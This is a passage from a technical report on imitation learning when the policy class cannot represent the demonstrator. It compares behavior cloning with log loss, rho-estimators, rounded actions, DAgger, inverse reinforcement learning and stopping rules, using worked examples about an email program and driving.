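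If every policy in the class excludes the action, as with the representative who telephones, log loss cannot rank them at all.

A language model converts each token's score into a positive probability, so it avoids exact zeros, but W can still be very large. In a simplified model with 100,000 tokens and scores between −10 and 10, the smallest possible probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and log W can reach 31.5. For a correspondence of 4,000 tokens, that makes H log W 126,000. Ignoring delta and the constant factor, the guarantee is vacuous unless the best policy's squared distance is below about 0.000016.

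These are worst-case results. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that problems with such ratios exist but do not estimate how often a person's behavior and a real model class would produce such a problem. Both Dutch examples need a rare group of clients on whom the better policy fails for the whole correspondence, and a more common group on whom the worse policy fails only briefly. If the candidate policies make the same kind of error, log loss may rank them sensibly.

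The ratio multiplies m, which may be tiny. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the ratio can be of order H for every method that minimizes a sum of separate losses for each step, so changing the loss function at each step does not remove the problem. But in their construction m is 2 to the power of −H, which is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100 replies, so an error a hundred times larger would still be negligible. They describe this as a caveat and leave a stronger construction as an open question. The result for log loss is more worrying because it allows m to be as large as about 1/(H log W), and the selected policy can then go wrong in a sizable share of trajectories. Other methods, such as the rho-estimator, avoid the growth with H but are much harder to compute.

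At the other extreme, m may be so large that the ratio hardly matters. If the person takes an excluded action once in a thousand tokens, for example, even the best policy in the class has almost no guarantee over 4,000 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt whether m is a meaningful measure of misspecification for the basic training of language models.

### Human movements rounded into tokens

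Steering angles and arm movements vary continuously, and for them m can take its largest possible value even when the imitation is excellent. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, considered a demonstrator whose action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From n examples, a learner can predict the action to within about 1/n, but in general never exactly. If neither the demonstrator nor the imitator randomizes, any error, however small, counts as a complete mismatch. The total variation distance is then 1, h² is 2, and the theorems above guarantee nothing. Useful guarantees for such actions must depend on the distance between actions.

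Many recent robot models are transformers that output tokens, so engineers divide the range of each movement into bins and train the model to predict the bin. If the bins for a steering angle are one degree wide and the car steers to the middle of the predicted bin, the angle can be off by up to half a degree even when the model predicts the right bin. The car's next position can then differ from the one in the recordings, which followed from the driver's exact angle, and training on more recordings does not remove this mismatch.

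In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) bound how much damage such rounding can do over a long episode. They assume that the class contains the rounded version of the demonstrator's policy, so rounding is the only source of misspecification. Their bounds also rely on stable dynamics, which they define by comparing two trajectories with the same random disturbances but different actions. In the strongest version of the condition, a difference of size d between the actions at one step changes the state k steps later by at most a constant times ηᵏd, where η is below 1.

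Under this condition, rounding errors cannot pile up without limit. If η is 0.9, the constant is 1 and each action is off by at most 0.5, then the state is off by at most 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5. A car that settles back after a small steering error behaves roughly like this. The condition fails for a system that is close to tipping over.

The imitator also reacts to the displaced state, so stability alone is not enough. Cao and Xie therefore require every policy in the class to be smooth in a probabilistic sense. If two states are close, the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions in those states must be small, so the imitator usually takes exactly the same action in both.

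With ε for the rounding error and up to one point per step, they proved that the expected loss of ordinary behavior cloning is, up to constants, at most

H × √(log(class size / delta)/n) + H²ε.

The second term follows the same pattern as the 2010 result. Rounding displaces the state by an amount proportional to ε, so at each step the imitator has a chance proportional to ε of taking a different action from the one it would have taken in the demonstrator's state. Over H steps, the chance of at least one such departure is of order Hε, and each departure can reduce the score by up to H points, so the term is of order H²ε. With H at 1,000, ε at 0.0001 and the constants left out, the term is 100 points out of a possible 1,000.

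Cao and Xie found two ways to reduce the rounding term to order H, or 0.1 points in the same example. The first requires evenly spaced bins and a demonstrator who does not randomize and reacts weakly to changes in the state. If a steady steering error of one unit can displace the car by ten, as in the example with η at 0.9, a displacement of one unit must change the driver's steering by less than a tenth of a unit, which is a weaker correction than many drivers would make.

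The second way is to learn a model of the surroundings as well. The program simulates an entire episode from the starting state, then carries out the simulated actions in the real world without observing the results. The simulated states should resemble the demonstrator's, and the rounding errors never feed back into the choice of actions. But the guarantee needs a second realizability assumption, for the model of the surroundings, and relies on stability to correct every deviation, so the method would be poorly suited to tasks like driving in traffic.

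A rounding term of order H is also the best possible in general. Cao and Xie proved a matching lower bound for methods that learn from rounded recordings and build the policy for each step without using data from later steps.

The choice of bins also matters. Some systems learn a set of representative actions from data instead of using evenly spaced bins. Cao and Xie constructed a stable system with a smooth, predictable demonstrator in which the average rounding error on the demonstrator's data is tiny, yet the rounded policy loses a constant fraction of the total reward. Evenly spaced bins always give nearby actions nearby representatives, but a learned set of this kind can send two nearly identical actions to representatives that are far apart, so a small displacement of the state can produce a very different movement.

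### Exponential growth without rounding

With continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon H even if the model outputs exact numbers rather than rounded ones and the system is stable, both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. Simchowitz and colleagues showed this by constructing a family of problems in which a learner can make its average error on the demonstrator's states as small as some ε. Their result covers imitators whose average action varies smoothly with the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For every method that produces such imitators, there is a problem in the family where the expected cost is at least of order 1.05^H times ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

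The proof uses two systems that look the same in all the demonstrations. For one choice of parameters, and ignoring the influence of a second coordinate, each step multiplies a sideways displacement by 1.5 in the first system and by −0.875 in the second. With no action applied, the first system is stable because the second coordinate counteracts the displacement. But in the demonstrations, the expert takes an action that cancels this influence, and an accurate imitator has to copy it. The expert also corrects sideways displacements, but in opposite directions in the two systems. No demonstration contains such a displacement, so the imitator cannot learn which correction is right.

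An imitator that responds in proportion to the displacement adds the same number to both multipliers. The best compromise is to add −0.3125, which gives 1.1875 in the first system and −1.1875 in the second. In either system the displacement then grows in size by about 19% per step, and after 50 steps it is about 5,400 times as large. The initial displacement comes from a different set of starting states, where the imitator has to learn a complicated function and gets it slightly wrong. If engineers knew how the system responds to actions, they could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep it stable.

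Simchowitz and colleagues warn that rounding errors can grow exponentially in the same way, whereas Cao and Xie's bound grows only with the square of H. Both assume stable systems, but they differ in what they assume about the imitator. An ordinary smooth policy always responds to a small displacement with a slightly different action, which may push the system further off. A policy that meets Cao and Xie's condition usually takes the same action as before, so the stable system can absorb the displacement. Cao and Xie confirm that errors can still grow exponentially for policies that are smooth only in the ordinary sense.

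Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several methods on a simulated version of their difficult system. As ordinary behavior cloning trained for longer, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it performed worse when acting alone. Random actions performed better than any of the learned policies. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning. They improved further when they executed four or eight actions at a time before observing the state again, and the exponential growth disappeared. This fits the theory, since an imitator that observes the state less often has fewer chances to respond wrongly to its own errors. Because the simulation was built to be hard, it does not show how often real robots have this problem.

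These remedies cannot work in general if the system is unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that any method that learns only from recordings can then have an error of order 2^H ε, capped at a constant level, even if its policies randomize or use the whole history. The factor 2^H is about a million after 20 steps.

More varied demonstrations can prevent the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that if the demonstrator's states are spread smoothly over a region, and the demonstrator's control is stable and smooth, the loss of ordinary behavior cloning grows only in proportion to H, apart from a term for states near the edge of the region. The recordings then show the demonstrator correcting small displacements in every direction. The natural unsteadiness of human movement may provide some of this variety, although the theorem assumes a demonstrator who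 always responds to the same state in the same way.

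## Estimators that limit the damage and what they cost to compute

With misspecification, behavior cloning can select a policy whose error is about H log W times that of the best policy in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues found that the recordings contain enough information to identify a better policy. Replacing log loss with a different loss reduces the error up to a point, but reducing it further would take too much computation.

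### Comparing policies in pairs

A method called the rho-estimator can use the recordings to find a policy almost as good as the best one, which shows that they contain enough information. In *Rho-estimators revisited*, Baraud and Birgé (2016) attribute several weaknesses of log loss to the logarithm having no upper limit, and replace the logarithm with a bounded function.

Take one recorded correspondence. Let a be the probability that policy A gives to the representative's replies in it, all multiplied together, and let b be the same for policy B. Define the deficit of A against B as

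(√b − √a) / (√b + √a).

The deficit is 0 if both policies fit the correspondence equally well, close to 1 if B fits far better, and close to −1 if A does. The estimator works in three steps.

1. For every pair of policies, add up the deficits over all recorded correspondences.
2. For every policy, find its largest total deficit against any rival.
3. Select the policy for which this largest total is smallest.

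If we used log(b/a) instead, each total would be the difference between two log losses, and the method would select the same policy as behavior cloning. A bounded score doesn't split this way, so the estimator has to compare policies in pairs.

In the Dutch example from the previous section, policy A usually fails the few clients who write in Dutch, while policy B sometimes opens in Dutch with clients who have Dutch names but write in English. A typical record of 100,000 correspondences gives these totals:

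| Correspondences | Number | Log loss of A | Log loss of B | Deficit of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client writes in Dutch | 10 | 2,303 | 0 | 10 |
| Dutch name, writes in English | 2,300 | 0 | 513 | −128 |
| All others | 97,690 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,303 | 513 | −118 |

Log loss selects policy B, but the rho-estimator selects policy A, which goes wrong far less often. Each Dutch correspondence adds 230 to A's log loss but only 1 to its deficit. If A never wrote in Dutch, its log loss would be infinite, but its total deficit would still be −118.

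The same limit protects against an unlucky record. In the variant with 230 correspondences, where a single Dutch writer makes log loss select B, that writer adds 1 to A's deficit against B and everyone else together subtracts about 13, so the rho-estimator still selects A.

### A constant approximation ratio

Baraud and Birgé proved that the average deficit tracks Hellinger distance even when the truth lies outside the class. With h² defined as in this report, the average deficit of a policy π against a rival π′ is at least (3/16)h²(π) − 2h²(π′) and at most 2h²(π) − (3/16)h²(π′).

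Suppose the record is unlimited, and the best policy in the class has squared distance m. Its average deficit against any rival is at most 2m. The selected policy's largest deficit is no bigger than the best policy's, so its deficit against the best policy is also at most 2m. If h² is the selected policy's squared distance, this deficit is at least (3/16)h² − 2m, so h² is at most (64/3)m, or about 21m.

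For a finite record, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − delta, up to a constant factor,

h² ≤ log(class size / delta)/n + m.

The bound contains neither the horizon nor W. The method needs only recordings, with no further access to the demonstrator. It doesn't require knowing how clients respond, because their behavior cancels in the ratio of b to a. The approximation ratio in the proof is 68. For the language model with 4,000 tokens per correspondence, m must be below about 0.03, instead of 0.000016, for the bound to guarantee anything. The data term is more than a hundred times larger than the one for behavior cloning under realizability, although that may partly reflect a loose proof.

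The estimator achieves this by giving little weight to rare failures. In an example with uniform distributions, *Rates of convergence of rho-estimators for sets of densities satisfying shape constraints* (2015) describes the estimator as behaving as if it ignored all data outside the interval from 0 to 1. Policy A still mishandles almost every client who writes in Dutch. It is the better choice if all correspondences matter equally, but a company might prefer policy B if the Dutch writers were the ones reporting a dangerous fault.

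The main drawback is the amount of computation the comparisons require. A class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs. A neural network's class is infinite, so engineers would have to search for the best policy and, for each candidate, also search for the rival that beats it by the most. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical compared with minimizing log loss.

### Two repairs to log loss

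Comparing policies in pairs takes little computation when there are only a few. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose boosted log loss, which splits the record, fits a policy by log loss on each of several parts, and uses the rho-estimator on the remaining data to choose among the fitted policies.

The repair removes the factor 1/delta from the approximation ratio, reducing it from order H log W / delta to order H log W. In the Dutch example with delta at 1%, the ratio falls from 23,000 to 230, ignoring constants. Each fit uses an independent part of the data and has at least an even chance of meeting the bound for delta at one half. With eight fits, the chance that all of them miss it is at most 0.4%, and only 28 pairs need comparing. Because each fit uses only part of the data, the data term grows by a factor of log(1/delta). The method requires only recordings, so it also works for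 a human demonstrator.

The other repair, smoothed log loss, removes W but requires the probability that the demonstrator gave to each recorded action. At every step, the loss uses a mixture of the candidate's probability and the demonstrator's, with weight 1/(H²n) on the demonstrator's. The mixture gives each recorded action at least that fraction of the demonstrator's probability, so an action the candidate rules out no longer causes an infinite loss. The ratio is then of order H log(Hn) / delta for any class, and selecting among several fits can again remove the 1/delta.

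A finite ratio can still be large. Suppose policy A never writes in Dutch, and one of the record's 10,000 correspondences, each containing 100 replies, is with a Dutch writer. Smoothing reduces A's loss on that correspondence from infinity to about 1,840, but policy B's total loss is about 51, so the method still selects B.

Smoothing whole correspondences instead of single replies works much better. The loss then uses the average of the two probabilities for each whole correspondence, so the Dutch correspondence adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to A's loss. B's total loss is about 24, so the method selects A. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this version has a constant approximation ratio. It also avoids the search over rivals, but they know of no efficient way to compute it, even for simple models.

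Smoothing suits distillation, where a small model imitates a large one whose probabilities engineers can read. To imitate a sales representative, engineers would have to estimate the representative's probabilities from the record, which is the original imitation problem, and any error in the estimate would enter the loss.

### The barrier for fitting one step at a time

Neither boosting nor smoothing each step removes the factor H. The lower bound by Rohatgi and colleagues from the previous section applies to every method that chooses the policy for each step using only the demonstrator's behavior up to that step. It holds even if the method knows that behavior exactly, so more data would not help.

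The proof amounts to a guessing game. The demonstrator always writes the same secret string of H zeros and ones, whatever the context. The context is a random binary string of the same length. At each step, the learner has to commit to a guess for the entire secret string. The policy writes the next digit of that guess, unless the context equals the guess, in which case it makes an error. If the learner used the true secret string at every step, the policy would fail in only one context out of 2^H. But at step 10 the learner knows only ten digits, and its guess for the next digit is wrong half the time, so it has to keep changing its guess. Each new guess adds a context in which the policy fails, and the number of failing contexts is on average of order H.

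The earlier caveat that m is only 2^−H in this construction applies because failing contexts are rare. The policy class also allows a separate rule for each step, unlike a language model.

Neither limitation matters for log loss. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example where a single number between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the model prefers ones, in every context and at every step. In a common context, the demonstrator tosses a fair coin for each token. In a rare context, which occurs with probability 1/H, the demonstrator writes only ones. Setting the number to 0 matches the common context exactly and gives an h² of at most 2/H. Minimizing log loss sets it to 1 instead, because the rare context contributes a loss at all H steps. This shifts each coin toss only slightly, but over the whole sequence h²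 is about 0.06, however large H is. When H is 10,000 tokens, that is about 300 times the error of the better setting.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, call the growth with H "a metric-induced artifact". If we measure both the imitator's error and the misspecification in KL divergence, log loss has a constant approximation ratio, because the per-step KL divergences sum exactly to the KL divergence of the whole sequence. The data term then depends on the horizon instead. Xu and colleagues consider this preferable because more data can reduce that term, and they prove that no method can avoid the dependence there.

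This is true of KL divergence, but it doesn't make wrong replies any rarer. In the Dutch example, policy B is the best policy by KL divergence, so the ratio is 1, yet B goes wrong about 46 times as often as A. The smallest KL divergence in the class can also be much larger than the smallest h². In the example by Jiang and colleagues, the smallest KL divergence stays above a fixed constant while m shrinks like 1/H. A company that cares about the probability of bad events therefore still has to deal with the growth.

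### What efficient algorithms can achieve

The barrier does not rule out fast methods that use whole sequences. To study them, Rohatgi and colleagues use autoregressive linear models. A fixed function turns the text so far and a candidate next token into d numbers. The model takes a weighted sum of these numbers and gives each token a probability proportional to the exponential of its sum. This is like a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Log loss is easy to minimize for these models, and minimizing it with boosting achieves a ratio of order H in polynomial time if the vocabulary and the sums are bounded.

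They then show that probably no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a near-constant ratio. The argument relies on the problem of learning parity with noise. Each example consists of n random bits and a label saying whether a secret subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones, but a fixed share of the labels are false. The fastest known algorithm for finding the subset takes time of order 2^(n/log n), and cryptographers have built systems on the assumption that the problem is hard. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) uses the same assumption to prove that learning from only the final token of each sequence is infeasible.

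Rohatgi and colleagues hide such a parity in a sequence of H tokens. Each token is biased toward the right answer by only about 1/√H, so the whole sequence is informative even though a single token reveals almost nothing. Some linear model approximates this behavior well, which makes m small. An efficient imitator with a near-constant ratio would therefore have to match the demonstrator closely enough to reveal the secret subset. The result rules out ratios that grow somewhat more slowly than any fixed power of H, even if the imitator may return a policy from outside the class. It doesn't cover imitators that have access to the demonstrator's probabilities.

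For models with a vocabulary of only two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm trades computing time for accuracy. It cuts each sequence of H tokens into blocks of K tokens and applies a relaxed version of the rho-estimator to each block. Each block has a constant ratio, and combining the H/K blocks gives a ratio of order H/K. The computing time is polynomial for any fixed K but grows extremely fast with K. If we set the unspecified constants to 1, sequences of 1,000 tokens in blocks of 10 would require more than 10⁶³ recordings.

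In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues improved on this with a polynomial-time algorithm for the same two-token models. Its ratio is of order √H, or of order d if d is smaller. For 10,000 tokens and a large d, the ratio is 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

When d is larger than √H, the algorithm gives each recorded trajectory a weight between 0 and 1 and limits the weighted trajectories' influence in any one direction. The penalty for ignoring a few extreme trajectories is small, but it is large for ignoring many ordinary ones. The algorithm then adds the unweighted influence multiplied by a small number t. If a share s of the trajectories is far more likely under the demonstrator than under the best policy, these trajectories cause two errors, of order s/t and tHs. Choosing t = 1/√H makes both of order s√H. If the best policy gives every trajectory at least half its true probability,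 s is zero and the ratio is constant.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that √H is the best possible ratio for polynomial-time algorithms that return a policy from the class and have to work for every d, unless randomized algorithms can solve all problems in NP in polynomial time. Barring that, such algorithms cannot match the rho-estimator's constant ratio, even for these simple models. It remains open whether an efficient algorithm could beat √H by returning a policy from outside the class.

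## Whether interaction or the option to stop helps

The methods described so far learn only from recordings. An imitator can also ask the demonstrator about situations it has reached on its own, practice in the real environment or a simulator, or stop when the recordings no longer show what to do.

### Asking about the imitator's own situations

The classic method for asking is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. For the email program it would work as follows:

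1. Train a policy on correspondences that the representative wrote.
2. Let this policy answer clients, and have the representative note the right reply at each point.
3. Add these answers to the record, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.
4. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on fresh data.

The record then includes threads in which the program has already made a mistake. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person steered a kart around a track floating in space. A linear model that learned only from the person's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger learned to get unstuck and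 covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in a stage. The Mario expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, so a linear imitator almost certainly could not represent its policy.

How much asking helps depends on how costly a single mistake is. Suppose the imitator takes one wrong action and the demonstrator then takes over for the rest of the episode. The recoverability constant, u, is the largest loss this can cause. If clients forgive an odd reply, u is about 1 point, but if they leave for good it can be as large as the horizon H. Ross and colleagues proved that the imitator's expected loss is at most

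u × H × e,

where e is its rate of disagreement with the demonstrator on the states that the imitator itself reaches. In the proof, the imitator acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator for the rest. Raising t by one changes a single action, which costs at most u if the two disagree, and after H such changes the imitator acts throughout. With e at 0.001 and 200 replies, the bound is 0.2 points if clients forgive and 40 if they leave.

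Making e small is hard because the states the policy reaches change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues therefore treat training as online learning. In each round the learner picks a policy, and its loss is that policy's disagreement rate on the states the policy reaches. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single policy in the class that does best on all those same states. With a no-regret method, the average regret per round goes to zero, so at least one of the policies picked has an e close to that best policy's average loss.

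Foster and colleagues showed that if the class contains the demonstrator, querying the demonstrator has no general advantage over cloning with log loss when we count demonstrated trajectories. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labeled states instead. Its variant of DAgger asks about one randomly chosen state per episode, and provably needs fewer labels than cloning if mistakes are easy to correct and a label doesn't cost much more than a recorded action. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic and belongs to the class. On several of four simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps per episode, the variant matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

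Asking the demonstrator can also reduce what the imitator has to represent. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can make up for any first action. Cloning has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can learn the correction from a few episodes.

Viano and colleagues turned this idea into a general algorithm, OVI. A representative might choose arbitrarily among equally good greetings, in a way that no small network could reproduce. The value of each greeting, meaning the expected total reward if the representative uses it and then continues as usual, is much simpler. OVI still relies on a realizability assumption, but about values instead of actions. It needs a class that contains the demonstrator's value function, but the demonstrator's policy need not be in a known class. It trains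 the policy one step at a time and queries the demonstrator about the states that the earlier steps lead to. Viano and colleagues also proved that recordings alone are not enough under this assumption, because the amount of data needed then grows with the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy class. In tests with ten rounds of queries, OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

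### When no policy in the class agrees with the demonstrator

Learning theorists call a method agnostic if it does not assume that the policy class contains the demonstrator. DAgger is agnostic, but without that assumption its error e approaches the error of whichever policy in the class does best on the states visited in a given run, rather than zero. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) lists this dependence on the run as a drawback, and adds that the learner may miss the best policy in the class. For language models, Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a strong expert is not necessarily a useful teacher for a student that cannot represent it.

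In the earlier example with Dutch clients, DAgger can get stuck on the worse policy if any client who receives a wrong reply leaves. DAgger starts from the representative's own correspondences, where policy A would get 90 of the 100 replies to each Dutch writer wrong. A therefore averages 0.009 wrong replies per correspondence, against 0.0046 for policy B, so DAgger picks B. Policy B answers Dutch writers correctly and keeps them as clients, so the new data also contain long Dutch threads, and A still has the higher error. If A answered the emails itself, each Dutch writer would leave after about one wrong reply, and the average would be only 0.0001 per correspondence. DAgger never runs A, so this lower error never appears in its data. It has no regret, yet it loses about 46 times as many clients as A would.

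Even achieving no regret is sometimes impossible. The proof for DAgger requires a strongly convex loss, and a simple count of disagreements is not strongly convex. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proved that, with this count as the loss, learners that must pick a policy from the class in every round cannot in general make their average regret go to zero.

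Their proof relies on the learner's choice of policy determining which states it faces. For example, suppose a road forks and each branch has 19 bends. The human driver goes left at the fork, and every bend on that road turns right. On the other road, every bend turns left. A wrong turn only causes a delay. The policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". On its own route, "always left" errs at all 19 bends and "always right" errs at all 20 turns, so the learner errs at least 95% of the time whichever it picks. But exactly one of the two policies is right at each turn, so over all the recorded routes, one of them errs at most half the time. The average regret, which is the difference between these error rates, is therefore always at least 45%.

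A mixed policy avoids the problem by drawing a policy from the class at every step. If the car goes left with probability 0.53 at each turn, it goes the wrong way half the time. Each of the two fixed policies also errs half the time on the same routes, so the mixed policy's regret is zero. Li and Zhang gave efficient algorithms that bring the average regret of mixed policies below any chosen ε with about 1/ε² answers from the expert, but only for a few kinds of policy class.

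MFTPL-P, the algorithm in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, works for any finite class if the learner can sample from a distribution that covers all the states its policies might reach. It trains an ensemble of policies, each on the record plus some randomly labeled states. It needs on the order of u²H²/ε² labels to bring the part of the loss due to regret below ε, while cloning needs on the order of H⁴/ε². For 100 steps and u equal to 1, cloning's count is larger by a factor of 10,000. Neither count includes the error of the best policy in hindsight, which more labels cannot remove. On simulated robots with networks too small to represent the expert, Li and Zhang found that the ensembles beat both DAgger and cloning. Further tests on two of the robots suggested that the ensembles did better because they collected more useful states to ask about.

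No agnostic method can be efficient for every class. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* cites a lower bound by Jia and colleagues that applies even if the expert reveals the value of any action on request. With a horizon of 20, finding a good policy in some class of about a million policies can take on the order of a million questions to the expert or a million simulated steps. Under realizability, the bounds grow only with the logarithm of the class size, which is about 14 for this class.

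### Practicing without further answers

If the demonstrator is no longer available, the imitator can still learn by practice which of its mistakes lead to trouble. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, studies inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between finding a reward function that scores the recorded demonstrations higher than the imitator and training the imitator to earn that reward. For a car, the possible rewards might include staying in the lane and obeying the speed limit.

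They first show that engineers can find a good policy from a reasonable number of demonstrations if they know how the environment responds to every action. For every pair of policies, the method, called a Scheffé tournament, finds the set of state-action combinations that one policy produces more often than the other. It then selects the policy whose frequencies on all these sets come closest to the recorded ones. With unlimited data, the expected loss is at most three times the effective horizon times D, where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the demonstrator's frequencies and those of the best policy in the class. With an effective horizon of 100 and a D of 0.001, this is 0.3 points out of 100. Like the rho-estimator, the tournament compares every pair of policies, so it is impractical for neural networks.

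For a practical algorithm, they replace realizability with a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. It compares how much a policy in the class could improve, on the states the demonstrator visits, by choosing the best action in each state freely and by switching to another policy in the class. The completeness error is the largest difference between these two improvements across all policies in the class and all rewards under consideration. A class that can only send emails excludes the representative who sometimes telephones, but its completeness error can still be zero if an email works as well as a call under every reward considered.

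The GUITAR algorithm has an expected loss of at most H times the completeness error, plus terms that more computation can reduce. Since the loss cannot exceed H, the bound is informative only if the completeness error is below 1. The completeness condition also does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake, which matters near a cliff edge.

Practice goes much faster if the imitator starts from states in the recordings, because it does not have to discover them by trial and error. Under misspecification, though, the imitator may be unable to reach some of those states itself. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. Practice from such states is at best wasted, and it can worsen the robot's behavior in the states it does reach. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that it is better to start from states the best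 policy in the class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so they suggest also starting from states in other data, such as imperfect demonstrations by the same kind of robot.

One set of experiments used a simulated four-legged ant in a maze. In one version a barrier blocked the expert's route, and in the other a time limit kept the ant from reaching the second half. Practice could start at the entrance, from the expert's states, or from the states of the best policy available to the ant. Starting from that policy's states led to the fastest learning, averaged over 5 or 10 runs, and was the only interactive method that solved the maze in the more strongly misspecified version. Other experiments used simulated robots whose limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the expert's. Starting from reachable states again led to faster learning than starting from the beginning, while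 cloning did poorly throughout. In these tests the additional starting states came from an optimal policy for the constrained robot, and engineers would rarely have such a policy.

### Stopping when rival explanations disagree

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang consider an imitator that must act in a changed environment. An imitator driving a car might have full recordings of a driver on dry roads, but only video of the same driver in snow, which shows where the car went but not how the driver steered. The imitator may stop at any point, for instance by pulling over. It should rarely stop on dry roads, and in snow it should do about as well as the driver until it stops.

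Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, is simplest when the driver never varies and belongs to the class:

1. Keep every policy that matches all the recorded actions, and let any one of them drive.
2. Choose a small committee of validators from the policies kept.
3. Continue as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The policies kept in step 1 are competing models of the driver, and one of them is correct. The committee has to stop the car before it deviates from the correct policy, even though that policy hasn't been identified.

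A few validators are enough. Suppose we draw K validators and one rival at random from the same distribution. On a given trajectory, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the car, so the rival disagrees before all the validators do with probability at most 1/(K + 1). By the minimax theorem from game theory, there is a way of drawing committees that achieves this bound on average against every rival. With 20 validators, the committee stops too late on at most 5% of the unlabeled trajectories on average, however large the class and however long the horizon. But for a million policies and a 1% chance of failure, the explicit bound requires about 2.7 million labeled trajectories and as many unlabeled ones to limit the stopping rate to 10% and the loss to 10% of its maximum.

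If the driver is outside the class, there may be no policy in the class that matches every recorded action. A modified version therefore lets validators disagree with some of the recordings, at a penalty. Let Δ be the chance that the best policy in the class departs from the driver at least once in an episode, in whichever environment that chance is higher. With unlimited data, the stopping rate and the loss are both of order √Δ. Adding validators makes a late stop less likely, but each validator makes errors that cause needless stops. With K validators, the late-stop problem is of order 1/K and the needless-stop problem is of order KΔ, and the two balance when K is about 1/√Δ. With the constants from the theorem, the stopping rate and the loss are each at most about 6% when Δ is 1 in 10,000, and at most about 60% when Δ is 1 in 100.

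This theorem covers only demonstrators who do not randomize. For those who do, another version keeps a running total of the squared Hellinger distances between the imitator and each validator, and stops when any total exceeds a set limit, but it again assumes realizability. Most people probably randomize and also lie outside the model class, so neither theorem applies to them.

Goel, Pei and Wang also tested an approximate version with 30 demonstrations per task. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and they took over whenever the imitator stopped.

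| Task | Change in the new environment | Episodes with a stop in the old environment | Share of the gap to the expert closed in the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walker | motors at 40% of their torque | 1.6% | 51% |

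Choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum. In the other tasks, a random committee did about as well. It mattered more that validators could disagree with the imitator in the new environment. For the walker, validators trained to disagree closed 51% of the gap, while ordinary clones closed 16%. When the only change was a single shove at the start of the walk, the method closed none of the gap, because the later states looked familiar.

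The handover relies on the assumption that a person can step in at any moment with no downside, as do the Bayesian imitators that pass uncertain choices to the demonstrator. The theorems also put no general limit on how often the imitator stops in the new environment, so it could stop in nearly every episode.

### When the imitator cannot see what the person sees

Neither interaction nor the option to stop helps much when the driver goes only after a pedestrian waves and the car cannot detect the wave. The disagreement rate stays at one half however many crossings the driver labels. The option to stop fails because the validators receive the same inputs as the car and may all agree to go when nobody has waved. Every deterministic policy is wrong at half the crossings, so Δ is at least 0.5 and the guarantee is vacuous.

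The car's history may contain the missing information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) analyzes experts who see variables the learner does not. If the history fully determines such a variable, the bound is the same as if nothing were hidden. For example, a pedestrian who has waved might stand still for two seconds, and a car that remembers this could learn when to go.

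Practice can help even without that information, because it shows what happens when the car goes at the wrong time. Suppose pedestrians who have not waved always step into the road, and the possible rewards are getting across promptly and avoiding collisions. A car that goes with probability q falls short of the driver by 0.5 − q on the first reward and by q/2 on the second. Inverse reinforcement learning minimizes the larger shortfall, so it sets q to one third. The car then causes a collision at one crossing in six, compared with one in four for a clone that goes half the time. If the engineers weight collisions ten times as heavily as delays, q falls to one twelfth and the collision rate to about 4%.

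## Aiming for good outcomes instead of a matching distribution

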